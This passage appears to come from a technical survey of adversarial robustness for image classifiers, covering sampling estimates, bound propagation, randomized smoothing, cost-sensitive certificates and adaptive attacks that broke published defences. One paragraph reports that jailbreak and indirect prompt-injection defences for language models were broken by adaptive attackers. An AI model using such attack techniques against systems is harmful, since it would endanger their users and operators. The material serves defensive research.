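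Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assuming that the network is always wrong in the others. This assumption is cautious, but it adds one percentage point to the estimate. The method therefore could not support a limit of 1 in 10,000 unless the tested cells covered more than 99.99% of use.

Several other assumptions are doubtful for images. The safe cell size depends on the closest pair of differently labelled images, and a new image could be closer than any pair in the data. The model also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, but real pictures vary in lighting, angle and focus, which change many pixels together. The majority vote makes sense only if the network does better than random guessing in every cell, but a network can be wrong about a whole type of picture. The variance formula treats the estimates for different cells as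 independent, although all the labels come from one network and all the shares from one data set. Zhao and colleagues discuss these difficulties and call their solutions for images preliminary.

### Estimating rare errors around one input

Engineers can also estimate probabilistic robustness around a single image by adding random noise to many copies of it and counting how often the network labels them correctly. The same binomial limits apply, but only to that image and that kind of noise.

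Sampling requires many noisy copies of an input when errors are rare. If one copy in a billion gets a wrong label, engineers need about a billion copies to expect a single error, and a hundred times as many to estimate the probability to within about 10%. Webb and colleagues address this with multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately likely ones. They measure how close the network is to a mistake with s(x), the difference between the raw scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label, which reaches zero when the two scores are equal.

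Engineers start with, for example, 1,000 noisy copies and set a threshold at the difference that only the closest tenth exceed. They replace the other copies with duplicates of that tenth. They then change all the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes a copy back below the threshold. The steps follow rules that keep the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to the region above the threshold. The engineers repeat the process with the new copies until the threshold reaches zero. If that takes nine thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. With 100 steps for each copy between thresholds, the calculation runs the network about 800,000 times.

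This method is more efficient, but its answer is less certain. The copies are no longer independent, so the Clopper–Pearson limit doesn't apply. The method can also miss errors in a small, isolated region if the score doesn't indicate them until a copy is almost inside the region. An engineer can repeat the calculation from different random starts and compare the results, although every run could miss the same region.

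### Training networks to withstand random noise

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods by how well the resulting networks handle random noise, using 229 networks trained on seven data sets. The next table shows some of the results for one common CIFAR-10 architecture. Noise of 0.03 changes each pixel value by up to about eight brightness steps.

| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Still correct, noise of 0.03 | Still correct, noise of 0.12 | Correct under AutoAttack |
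|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% |

AT-PR is a form of adversarial training meant to make a network robust to random noise. For each image, it finds several adversarial examples and trains on the one surrounded by the largest region in which the network is always wrong. This takes over five times as long as standard adversarial training.

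*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise "for free", and suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The table supports this for strong noise. For weak noise, the result depends on whether images that the network mislabels even without noise count as failures. The two noise columns exclude these images, and the adversarially trained network has more of them. If they count as failures, that network labels about 83.5% of all images correctly at a noise level of 0.03, compared with 92.6% for the ordinary network and 93.3% for the one trained with noise. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better than the ordinary one, with 79.5% compared with 44.6%. An operator who expects only mild sensor noise may therefore do better with training with noise, which takes less compute than adversarial training.

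Averages can also hide differences between images. Under noise of 0.03, the ordinary network keeps the correct label 97.64% of the time on average, but for about one in ten of the images it classified correctly without noise, it misclassifies more than 1% of the noisy copies. With adversarial training, this happens for only about one image in fifty.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by a different Zhang and colleagues, reports that its method gives higher resistance to random noise than standard adversarial training does. The method starts each training example as pure noise and moves it in 100 small steps towards both the original image and a wrong label, adding a little randomness at each step.

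On CIFAR-10, under the strongest random noise tested, the same architecture kept the correct label for 80.62% of noisy copies, up from 77.03% with standard adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same. But under an attack with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 32.53%, down from 45.80% with standard adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the lower weight their method gives to extreme examples, but their comparison doesn't support that. Accuracy under attack was 32.15% without the weighting, almost the same as with it. Each weight is proportional to exp(−0.001 × loss), so an example with a loss of 10 still counts 99% as much as one with a loss of zero. The change in how the method generates examples is a more likely cause of the fall.

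### Sampling as a check on each output

An operator can also sample around an input while the system is running. In DEM, a method from Katz and colleagues, the system makes 1,000 noisy copies of every input and counts how many get the same label as the original. If the count exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the label; otherwise it passes the input to a person. The researchers expect adversarial examples to lie in small regions that the network mislabels, so that many of the noisy copies fall outside the region and get a different label.

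The best noise level and threshold vary from label to label. Katz and colleagues set both by trying the method on genuine images and on adversarial ones, giving more weight to catching the adversarial ones. They used 80% of the images for this and kept the rest for the final test.

On two CIFAR-10 networks, DEM caught between 86% and 99% of adversarial images and accepted between 50% and 99% of genuine ones, depending on the network and the label. An earlier detection method caught only 30% to 57% of the adversarial images, although it accepted more of the genuine ones for most labels. DEM worked best for frogs and worst for cats. About half the genuine cat images would go to a person, so a system that processes many cat images would save its staff little work.

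According to the paper's introduction, the results for some labels are good enough for aerospace regulations, but according to its evaluation section, the overall results are not. The tests are too small to support even the claim about some labels. On one network, DEM caught 99% of 452 adversarial images labelled "frog". Even if it had caught all 452, its true miss rate could still be about 0.7%.

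All the adversarial images also came from one standard attack that did not account for DEM. An attacker who knows about the check can look for an image whose noisy copies get the same wrong label. AT-PR already does a similar search during training, for the largest region in which the network is always wrong.

### Random samples and attackers who search

In the *PRBench* results, the network trained with uniform noise keeps the correct label on 99.12% of noisy copies, but AutoAttack makes it mislabel every image. Both figures can be right because even a tiny share of the possible perturbations is an enormous number.

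If each value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to eight brightness steps in either direction, it can take up to 17 levels, so there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, altered versions of one picture. If engineers test 100,000 random versions and find no mistake, the result supports an error probability below 3 in 100,000, which still allows about 10³⁷⁷⁵ versions that fool the network. Even an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would leave about 10³⁶⁸⁰ of them. A random sample would almost never include one, but an attacker with the weights can calculate which changes lead towards one.

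The choice of noise matters too, and engineers rarely know exactly what noise a system will meet. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore search for a distribution of perturbations that is unfavourable to the network. They define robustness as the lowest probability of a correct label under any distribution in a permitted set:

NPPR(x, y) = inf over ω in P of P[f(x + d) = y], with d drawn from ω

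Here ω is a distribution that never exceeds the perturbation budget, P on its own is the permitted set, and inf means the greatest lower bound.

To search the set, they combine several bell-shaped distributions into a mixture. Using training images, they adjust the distributions' positions, widths and proportions until the perturbations reduce the network's lead for the correct label as much as possible. They then draw random perturbations from the mixture for test images. In some versions, the mixture depends on the image or its true label.

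The table shows how often one CIFAR-10 network kept the correct label. The third column gives the lowest result from four versions of the search. The attack is ten steps of projected gradient descent.

| Budget | Uniform noise | Least favourable distribution found | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 95.57% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 86.51% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 64.88% | 0.05% |

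At 8/255, the error probability under the unfavourable distribution is about 13%, nearly twenty times that under uniform noise. An engineer who assumed uniform noise without evidence could therefore greatly underestimate the error probability, even with no attacker involved.

The search doesn't always find the lowest value, although Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. At 16/255, the version that adapts to both the image and the label got down to only 76.27%, while the version that adapts to the label alone reached 64.88%. The more flexible version should get at least as low, so it must have stopped short of its minimum. The true minimum for the label-only version could also be lower than the figure in the table. An operator can use these numbers to show that a network is sensitive to the choice of noise, but not as a guaranteed lower bound.

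Wang and colleagues also prove that if the permitted set includes every distribution within the budget, the lowest probability of a correct label equals the worst-case result. If an image has a harmful perturbation, one permitted distribution produces that perturbation every time, so the probability of a correct label under that distribution is zero. An attacker who has found the perturbation can get the same result by submitting it.

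## Proving the bound for all small perturbations

An attacker needs only one harmful perturbation, and random sampling will almost never find it. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change an input's label in a specified way. Engineers can produce one by bounding every value inside the network, or by adding random noise to the input and deriving a bound from the noise's statistical properties. Both methods are conservative, so an input without a certificate may still be safe.

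### Propagating bounds through the network

Bound propagation starts from the range each pixel value can take. With a budget of 0.1, a pixel value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The software uses these ranges to calculate the range of every value in the first layer, then does the same for each later layer, up to the output scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no change within the budget can cause a mistake.

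The simplest version, interval bound propagation, often gives ranges that are too wide because it ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose a pixel value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one neuron outputs x, and another outputs x − 0.1. If the correct label's lead is the first output minus the second, it is always 0.1. But interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible second output (0.5) from the smallest possible first output (0.4), gets a lower bound of −0.1, and fails to prove that the label stays the same.

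Convex relaxation keeps track of such links by describing the possible values with linear inequalities. The main difficulty is the ReLU, a common step in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the number entering a ReLU, ẑ, can lie anywhere between a negative limit ℓ and a positive limit u, the relaxation allows any output z for which

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u · (ẑ − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

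If a ReLU's input limits are −1 and 1, an input of 0 produces an output of 0, but the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.5. Although this slack can build up over many layers, the relaxation makes finding the correct label's lowest possible lead a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The relaxation includes every output the real network can produce, so if the lead stays positive in the relaxed problem, it also stays positive in the real network.

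The computation required rises quickly with the size of the network. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, used a convex relaxation whose computation grows with the square of the network's size in the worst case, and they had to add an approximation for CIFAR-10. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that interval methods typically need only one pass through the network, but that this pass takes enough time and graphics memory to limit the size of network that engineers can certify. The methods also require changes to training, because ordinary training tends to produce networks with very loose bounds.

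### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid calculating anything inside the network. They build a new classifier, g, from the network, f. To label an input x, g considers many copies of x with random noise added and chooses the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P[f(x + e) = c], with e drawn from N(0, σ²I)

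The noise e changes each pixel value independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's label stays the same for every change with an L2 distance below

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.84. R is the certified radius.

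If an attacker moves an image by a distance d, its cloud of noisy copies moves too, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap when d is small compared with σ. The proof relies on this overlap, which limits how much the share of copies with a given label can change. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. There, the top label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The two become equal at d = R. For any longer move, some network with the same two starting probabilities does change its label, so nobody can prove a larger radius from those probabilities alone.

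The theorem holds for a network of any size or design. However, it applies to g and not to f, so an operator who wants the guarantee must use g and run the network on many noisy copies of every input. The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correct at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 2.0, they certified at most 19%, using one that labelled 57% of unaltered images correctly.

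These radii are small. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each pixel value by about 2.3 brightness steps, compared with eight in the usual L∞ budget. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, it moves each value by only a third of a step.

### What smoothing costs

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top label and 100,000 new copies to find a lower confidence limit for its probability. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card from 2018. At that speed, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. They certified only 500 ImageNet images.

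Labelling an input without certifying it takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images because the leading label was not clearly ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An operator needs a plan for abstentions, particularly since an attacker can cause them by choosing a change that leaves two labels nearly tied.

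Smoothing needs no more memory than the network itself, and engineers can spread the copies over as many machines as they have. The total computation can still be very large. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples per prompt in each configuration to certify 50 harmful prompts for a language model, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight high-end chips.

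Smoothing usually certifies more images on large data sets than methods that analyse the network directly. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certified 56.08% of ImageNet images as correct at a radius of 0.14, using 2,000 runs of the network per image. The best direct method they list reached 41.2%, though the networks differ, so the comparison is rough. The direct methods also need only one run per image and have no sampling error.

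### Certifying against harmful mistakes only

A standard certificate rules out every change of label, including harmless ones. Zhang and Evans adapted bound propagation to a cost matrix, counting only the confusions with a cost above zero. For a true label y and a harmful label k, convex relaxation gives a lower limit Jₖ on the score of y minus the score of k. If Jₖ is at least zero for every harmful k, they count the image as cost-sensitive robust. They define

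cost-sensitive robust error = 1 − (robust images) / (images whose class has a harmful confusion)

The cost-sensitive robust error is an upper limit on the share of images that an attacker can push into a severe error within the perturbation budget, counting only images from classes with harmful confusions. If 5% of inputs are pedestrians, all severe errors start from pedestrians, and the cost-sensitive robust error is 30%, then the attacker can cause severe errors on at most 1.5% of all inputs.

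When harmful confusions have different costs, they use

robust cost = Σ C(y, k) · 1[Jₖ < 0] / (images whose class has a harmful confusion)

where the sum runs over those images and over every harmful label k for each. This measure can exaggerate the harm, because it adds up all the mistakes that the proof fails to rule out, while an attacker can cause only one per input. In the driving example, a pedestrian whom the network might mistake for a cyclist, a plastic bag or a clear road adds 200 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,200 to the total, but no single mistake costs more than 1,000. An operator who wants the worst-case expected cost should take the largest of the three.

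To train a network, Zhang and Evans minimise

average cross-entropy + w · Σⱼ averageⱼ [ log(1 + Σₖ C(j, k) · exp(−Jₖ)) ]

The outer sum runs over classes with a harmful confusion, averageⱼ is the average over images of class j, and w sets the balance between the two parts. With a cost of 1, a harmful label that is provably 3 points behind adds about 0.05 to the logarithm, while one that might be 3 points ahead adds about 3.05. Raising the cost to 10 increases the first figure to 0.40, so training continues to widen the lead over the most harmful labels. The second part leaves out harmless confusions. Unlike the printed loss of the 2018 proposal, the first part rewards full confidence in the true label.

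The table compares their networks with one they trained to resist all mistakes equally. The budget is an L∞ distance of 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Harmful confusions | Robust error, equal training | Robust error, cost-sensitive training | Ordinary error, equal training | Ordinary error, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.39% | 3.00% |
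| MNIST, any digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.39% | 3.29% |
| MNIST, any misreading of an odd digit | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.39% | 3.30% |
| CIFAR-10, frog labelled bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 31.80% | 27.88% |
| CIFAR-10, any mistake on a dog | 57.20% | 28.90% | 31.80% | 30.69% |
| CIFAR-10, animal labelled as a vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% | 31.80% | 26.65% |

Cost-sensitive training helps most when only a few kinds of misclassification are harmful. It reduced the robust error by about 90% when the only harmful mistake was reading a 4 as a 9, but only by about 30% when every misreading of an odd digit counted as harmful. On CIFAR-10, it also made the networks more accurate, probably because they no longer had to be robust against harmless mistakes.

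Zhang and Evans also tried a cost matrix for cheque fraud, which counts only errors that read a digit as a larger one and sets the cost to the square of the difference. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947, while the ordinary error rose only from 3.39% to 3.47%. Like the digit graph of 2018, this matrix does not account for the digit's position in the amount.

The CIFAR-10 networks mislabel more than a quarter of unaltered images, which makes them too inaccurate for most practical uses. The proof also covers only a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. Zhang and Evans themselves describe the networks for which such proofs were feasible as toy models.

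### A larger radius against harmful labels

In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the use of cost matrices to larger networks. The ordinary radius depends on the runner-up label, whether or not that label is harmful. Xin and colleagues instead compare the top label only with harmful labels. Their pairwise radius uses the probability of one chosen harmful label, while their groupwise radius uses the probability of the most likely harmful label.

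Suppose σ is 0.5 and the image shows a pedestrian. The smoothed classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.80, a harmless runner-up ("fallen branch") 0.15 and a harmful label ("clear road") 0.02. Other harmless labels share the remaining 0.03. Then

ordinary radius = 0.25 · (Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.15)) = 0.25 · (0.842 + 1.036) ≈ 0.47

radius against "clear road" = 0.25 · (Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.02)) = 0.25 · (0.842 + 2.054) ≈ 0.72

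The next table shows how far an attacker could move each probability in the worst case.

| Size of the change (L2) | "Pedestrian", at least | "Fallen branch", at most | "Clear road", at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

At a distance of 0.60, an attacker may be able to make "fallen branch" the top label, but the car stops for that too. "Clear road" cannot become the top label, because "pedestrian" remains more likely. The cost matrix therefore extends the guaranteed distance by about half without changing the network.

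A second harmful label with a probability of 0.005 would have a pairwise radius of about 0.85. The groupwise radius would stay at 0.72, since an attacker who wants any severe error will aim for the easier label. An operator with a limit on severe errors needs the groupwise radius, while the pairwise radius is useful for calculating costs.

Xin and colleagues prove that the pairwise radius is at least as large as the groupwise radius, which is at least as large as the ordinary one. The groupwise radius compares the top label with a subset of the rivals used for the ordinary radius, and the pairwise radius uses a subset of those, so the strongest rival cannot become stronger. The groupwise and ordinary radii are equal if every wrong label is harmful or if the runner-up is a harmful label.

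The proof requires that the top label is not itself harmful. If the smoothed classifier already labels the pedestrian "clear road", the severe error has happened and there is nothing to certify. Xin and colleagues set the radius to zero for any wrong label, which is stricter than limiting severe errors requires. If the classifier labeled the pedestrian "fallen branch", one could still use the same mathematics to prove that no small change would produce "clear road".

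### Estimating the radius from samples

Engineers can only estimate these probabilities, so Cohen and colleagues calculate a lower confidence limit for p_A and assume that a single rival has all the remaining probability. For the pedestrian, this reduces the ordinary radius from 0.47 to at most 0.42, even with unlimited samples, because the assumed rival has a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.15.

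That assumption would lose most of the benefit of the cost matrix, so Xin and colleagues also estimate the harmful labels directly. They accept a total error probability of α, assign half of it to the lower limit for the top label, and divide the other half equally among upper limits for the harmful labels. With α = 0.001 and four harmful labels, each upper limit has at most a 0.000125 probability of being wrong. The probability that any of the five limits is wrong is then at most 0.001. They put the lower limit for the top label and the highest of the upper limits into the radius formula.

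If 100,000 noisy copies of the pedestrian image produce exactly the expected counts, with one harmful label, this method certifies a radius of about 0.71, and Cohen and colleagues' method certifies about 0.41. With 1,000 copies, the radii fall to about 0.61 and 0.35.

Splitting α makes each limit slightly looser, so the older method sometimes gives a larger radius, mainly when a harmful label is the runner-up. On CIFAR-10 images of cats, with a network trained on noisy images, the older method gave the larger radius for 0.9% of images when one label was harmful and for 22.1% when all nine other labels were. The algorithm therefore calculates both radii and returns the larger.

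Choosing the larger radius slightly weakens the guarantee. Xin and colleagues prove that their radius is valid with probability at least 1 − α, and the same holds for the older one, but an error in either calculation can make the chosen radius invalid. Both calculations use the same samples, and accounting for this overlap gives a total error probability of at most 1.5α. An engineer can correct for this by starting with two thirds of the intended α, which hardly changes the radius.

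### Training for larger radii

Xin and colleagues also train the network to have larger radii where they matter. Their method, Margin-CS, combines ordinary cross-entropy on noisy images with two penalties. One applies to images from classes without harmful confusions when their radius is below a threshold. The other applies to the remaining images, with a separate penalty for each harmful label, weighted by its cost. Label counts cannot be used in training, so they use the network's average output probabilities instead.

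The following results are for an L2 budget of 0.5 and noise of 0.5. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. "Reweighted" is the best result among three existing training methods that Xin and colleagues modified to give more weight to images from sensitive classes.

| Harmful confusions | Certified, ordinary noise training | Certified, reweighted | Certified, Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class as any other | 22.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
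| CIFAR-10, one class as several others | 33.6% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, one class as one other | 50.4% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Imagenette, one class as any other | 64.6% | 73.3% | 81.1% |
| Imagenette, one class as one other | 88.5% | 91.1% | 94.7% |

When every misclassification of one CIFAR-10 class is harmful, reweighting accounts for nearly all of the improvement, so an operator could reasonably choose that simpler method. Margin-CS is clearly better when the only mistake that matters is confusing one particular class with another. Its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 67%, slightly above the 65.4% of ordinary noise training.

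On one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, at an L2 budget of 0.25, Margin-CS certified 93.5% of images and Zhang and Evans's method certified 92.4%. But the network trained with Margin-CS had an overall accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 61.2% for the other network. Bound propagation took too much computation to run on the larger images.

The most realistic test used HAM10k, a set of photographs of pigmented skin lesions. Xin and colleagues penalized calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse error. The certified share was 34.4% with Margin-CS, compared with 11.8% with ordinary noise training. The certified share never exceeds the recall in any row of the results, which suggests that it is calculated over malignant lesions only.

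Even the improved network would be unsafe for diagnosis. Its accuracy was 83.2% but its recall was 41.3%, so it missed more than half of the malignant lesions without any attack. Accuracy was much higher than recall because most of the lesions are benign. An ordinary network without smoothing had nearly the same recall, 39.3%, though with far more false alarms.

Xin and colleagues also point out that, in the worst case, the work of certifying every confusion separately grows with the square of the number of labels. They expect most operators to care about only a few confusions.

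### From certified images to a severe error rate

Each certificate covers one image, so to get an upper limit on the severe error rate, the operator tries to certify every image in a labelled test set drawn from the source named in the claim. An image passes if the smoothed classifier gives it a harmless label and the proof shows that no change within the budget can produce a harmful label. The operator counts every other image as a severe error.

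If 9,300 of 10,000 images pass and all the certificates are valid, an attacker can cause severe errors on at most 7% of the 10,000. Three kinds of statistical error remain.

The first uncertainty comes from the choice of images. With 700 failures in 10,000 images, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate across the whole image source is about 7.4%.

Some certificates may also be invalid because of unlucky noise. If α is 0.001, each vulnerable image has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a certificate, so at most 0.1% of images from the source are both vulnerable and certified. The operator can add this 0.1% to the limit, as long as the noise is new for each image.

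Finally, the deployed system must estimate the smoothed classifier's label from a limited number of noisy copies. With probability at least 1 − α, Cohen and colleagues' prediction method either abstains or returns the label that the smoothed classifier would give with unlimited samples. If the operator uses α = 0.001 again, this step adds another 0.1%, for a total of about 7.6%.

A stricter claim requires a smaller α. A limit of 0.01% can't be supported if invalid certificates alone could account for 0.1%. Lowering α has little effect on the certified radius. With 100,000 copies, changing α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the pedestrian's certified radius by less than 0.01.

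The images that fail are a much bigger obstacle. The limit in the bank's invented claim was 0.1% of cheques. The lowest failure rate that Zhang and Evans report is 0.14%, for handwritten digits misread as 1, and the lowest in Xin and colleagues' table for Imagenette is 5.3%. An operator can use current certificates to support a limit of a few per cent on a small set of harmful confusions, but will struggle to support the stricter limits that hazard analysis usually produces. A few per cent may be enough if the rest of the system can catch most of these errors.

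### Certificates for attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet make systems secure. Their main objection is that a certificate applies to the label the network predicts, which may be wrong. The certificate gives the distance from the input within which that label can't change, whether or not someone has already altered that input.

For example, suppose a flat boundary separates "pedestrian" from "clear road", and a photograph of a pedestrian lies 0.42 from it. With noise of 0.5, the smoothed classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.80 and certifies a radius of 0.42. An attacker who moves the image 0.84 straight across the boundary gets the label "clear road" with the same probability and radius. If the car accepts every label with a radius above 0.4, it will accept this incorrect one.

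The attacker in this example had to exceed the certified radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that if the attacker stays within it, a certificate on the received input proves that the attack didn't change the label. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.42 and the attacker can change images by at most 0.4, the original photograph must lie inside the radius, so the network gives it the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant under this assumption, but without the original, nobody can check in operation how far an attacker has moved the received image from it.

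A rate measured on a labelled test set avoids part of this problem. The operator knows the true labels of the test images and knows that nobody has attacked them, so a certificate for a wrong, harmful label counts as a failure. The resulting limit of 7.6% applies to the success rate of any attacker who receives a random image from the same source and stays within the budget, and the operator doesn't have to recognise which live inputs the attacker has altered. Cullen and colleagues' objection therefore rules out using a certificate to test whether a live input is genuine, but it doesn't rule out using certificates to limit the attacker's success rate.

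The reply depends on the attacker receiving a random image, so it holds for the thief with stolen cheques but not for the dishonest customer, who can use a copy of the network to try to certify dozens of cheques and then attack one that fails. The limit also doesn't hold if the mix of ordinary inputs changes, or if the attacker alters images in ways the budget doesn't cover.

Zargarbashi and colleagues use the same kind of average guarantee to reduce the computation needed to certify inputs as they arrive. Their method, ProxC, approves an input if the network is confident enough about a single noisy copy. To set the threshold, the operator runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unaltered images and chooses the lowest confidence threshold that noisy copies of the uncertified images rarely pass. The operator doesn't need the images' true labels. In their tests, they set the threshold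 so that, on average, an attack would change the label of at most 5% of inputs without ProxC rejecting them.

On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, ProxC approved 56.11% of images using 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of which were used to choose the label. Full smoothing certified 70.06% with 2,000 runs per image. The measured rate of wrong approvals was 2.29%. When the system used full smoothing for every image that ProxC rejected, it approved 72.35% with an average of 829 runs.

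The 5% is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the rate can be higher for some classes. It includes only changes from the label on the unaltered image, so the network's ordinary mistakes are extra. Lowering the limit takes more calibration images. By the paper's formula, a limit of 0.1% at the same radius would need at least about 2,700, even if none of the uncertified images passed.

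Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing them where no successful change exists, and recommend that only trusted people see them. Restricting access makes sense when attackers have black-box access to the model, but an attacker with the weights can calculate the certificates anyway. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other security measures. A supplier can reduce that risk by publishing, alongside any certified figure, the budget, the source of the test images and the share of images that failed.

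## Testing the bound against attackers who adapt to it

A certificate covers every attack within its budget, but current certificates cannot guarantee a severe error rate below a few per cent. An operator who needs a stricter limit, or whose network is too large to certify, has to attack the network and count the severe errors. The measured rate is only a lower bound on the rate an attacker can achieve, because a stronger attack may succeed on images where this one failed.

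### Defensive distillation

The true misclassification rate under attack can be far above the measured one. In its developers' tests, a training method called defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of images.

To distil a network, developers divide its raw scores by a constant, usually 100, before converting them to probabilities. They then train a second network of the same design, with the same division, to reproduce these probabilities, and remove the division before using it. The second network learns to compensate for the division by making its raw scores about 100 times larger. In an ordinary network, a wrong label that scores 5 points below the correct one gets about 0.7% as much probability. When the gap is 100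 times larger, at 500 points, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer normally rounds to zero. Small changes to the image then have no measurable effect on the probabilities, so an attacker who relies on these effects can't tell which changes would help.

Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores instead. They found that distillation did make some attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, the average L∞ change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong label rose from about three brightness steps to about six, still within the usual limit of eight. On MNIST it rose only slightly.

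They also measured how much harder it is to reach one particular label than any wrong label. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 change was 0.17 for the easiest wrong label and 0.51 for the hardest. On ImageNet, it was 0.32 for any wrong label and 2.22 for the hardest of 100 randomly chosen labels. An attacker who needs a severe error may therefore have to change the image more, but these attacks still succeeded for every target label.

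### How later defences held up

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences presented at one conference with claims of white-box robustness. Seven worked mainly by making the attacker's gradient calculations useless, much as distillation had. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, but could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, which both used adversarial training.

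One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The developers' own results had already suggested a problem, because a black-box attack lowered accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack did.

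Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack against it. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, compared with about a third in 2018. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers' own. They conclude that this kind of test cannot be fully automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. A good score under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a new type of defence is robust.

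Defences for language models have also failed against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences meant to keep a model from being talked out of its rules or following instructions hidden in the documents it reads. They broke all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, likewise treats fixed attacks as a baseline that misses what a resourceful attacker would do. Relying on fixed attacks is the same testing error in image classifiers, but these percentages don't carry over to them, because an attacker who writes text has no pixel budget.

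Across the three studies, researchers at least partly broke 32 of 34 defences. The sample isn't random, and researchers looking for broken defences may choose ones that seem doubtful. Even so, operators should expect a new defence's low attack success rate to rise once someone competent designs an attack against it. Adversarial training has held up much better. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and such a network published that year still scores 44.04% in the RobustBench ranking.

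### Attacks that stop at a harmless label

A strong attack can give a misleading result if it aims for the wrong kind of mistake. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied a defence that gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes an extra "dummy" label. The defence trains the network to give attacked images the dummy label of their true class, then converts that label back to the true class. AutoAttack lowers the score of the true label, so the image moves to the dummy label and the system still classifies it correctly.

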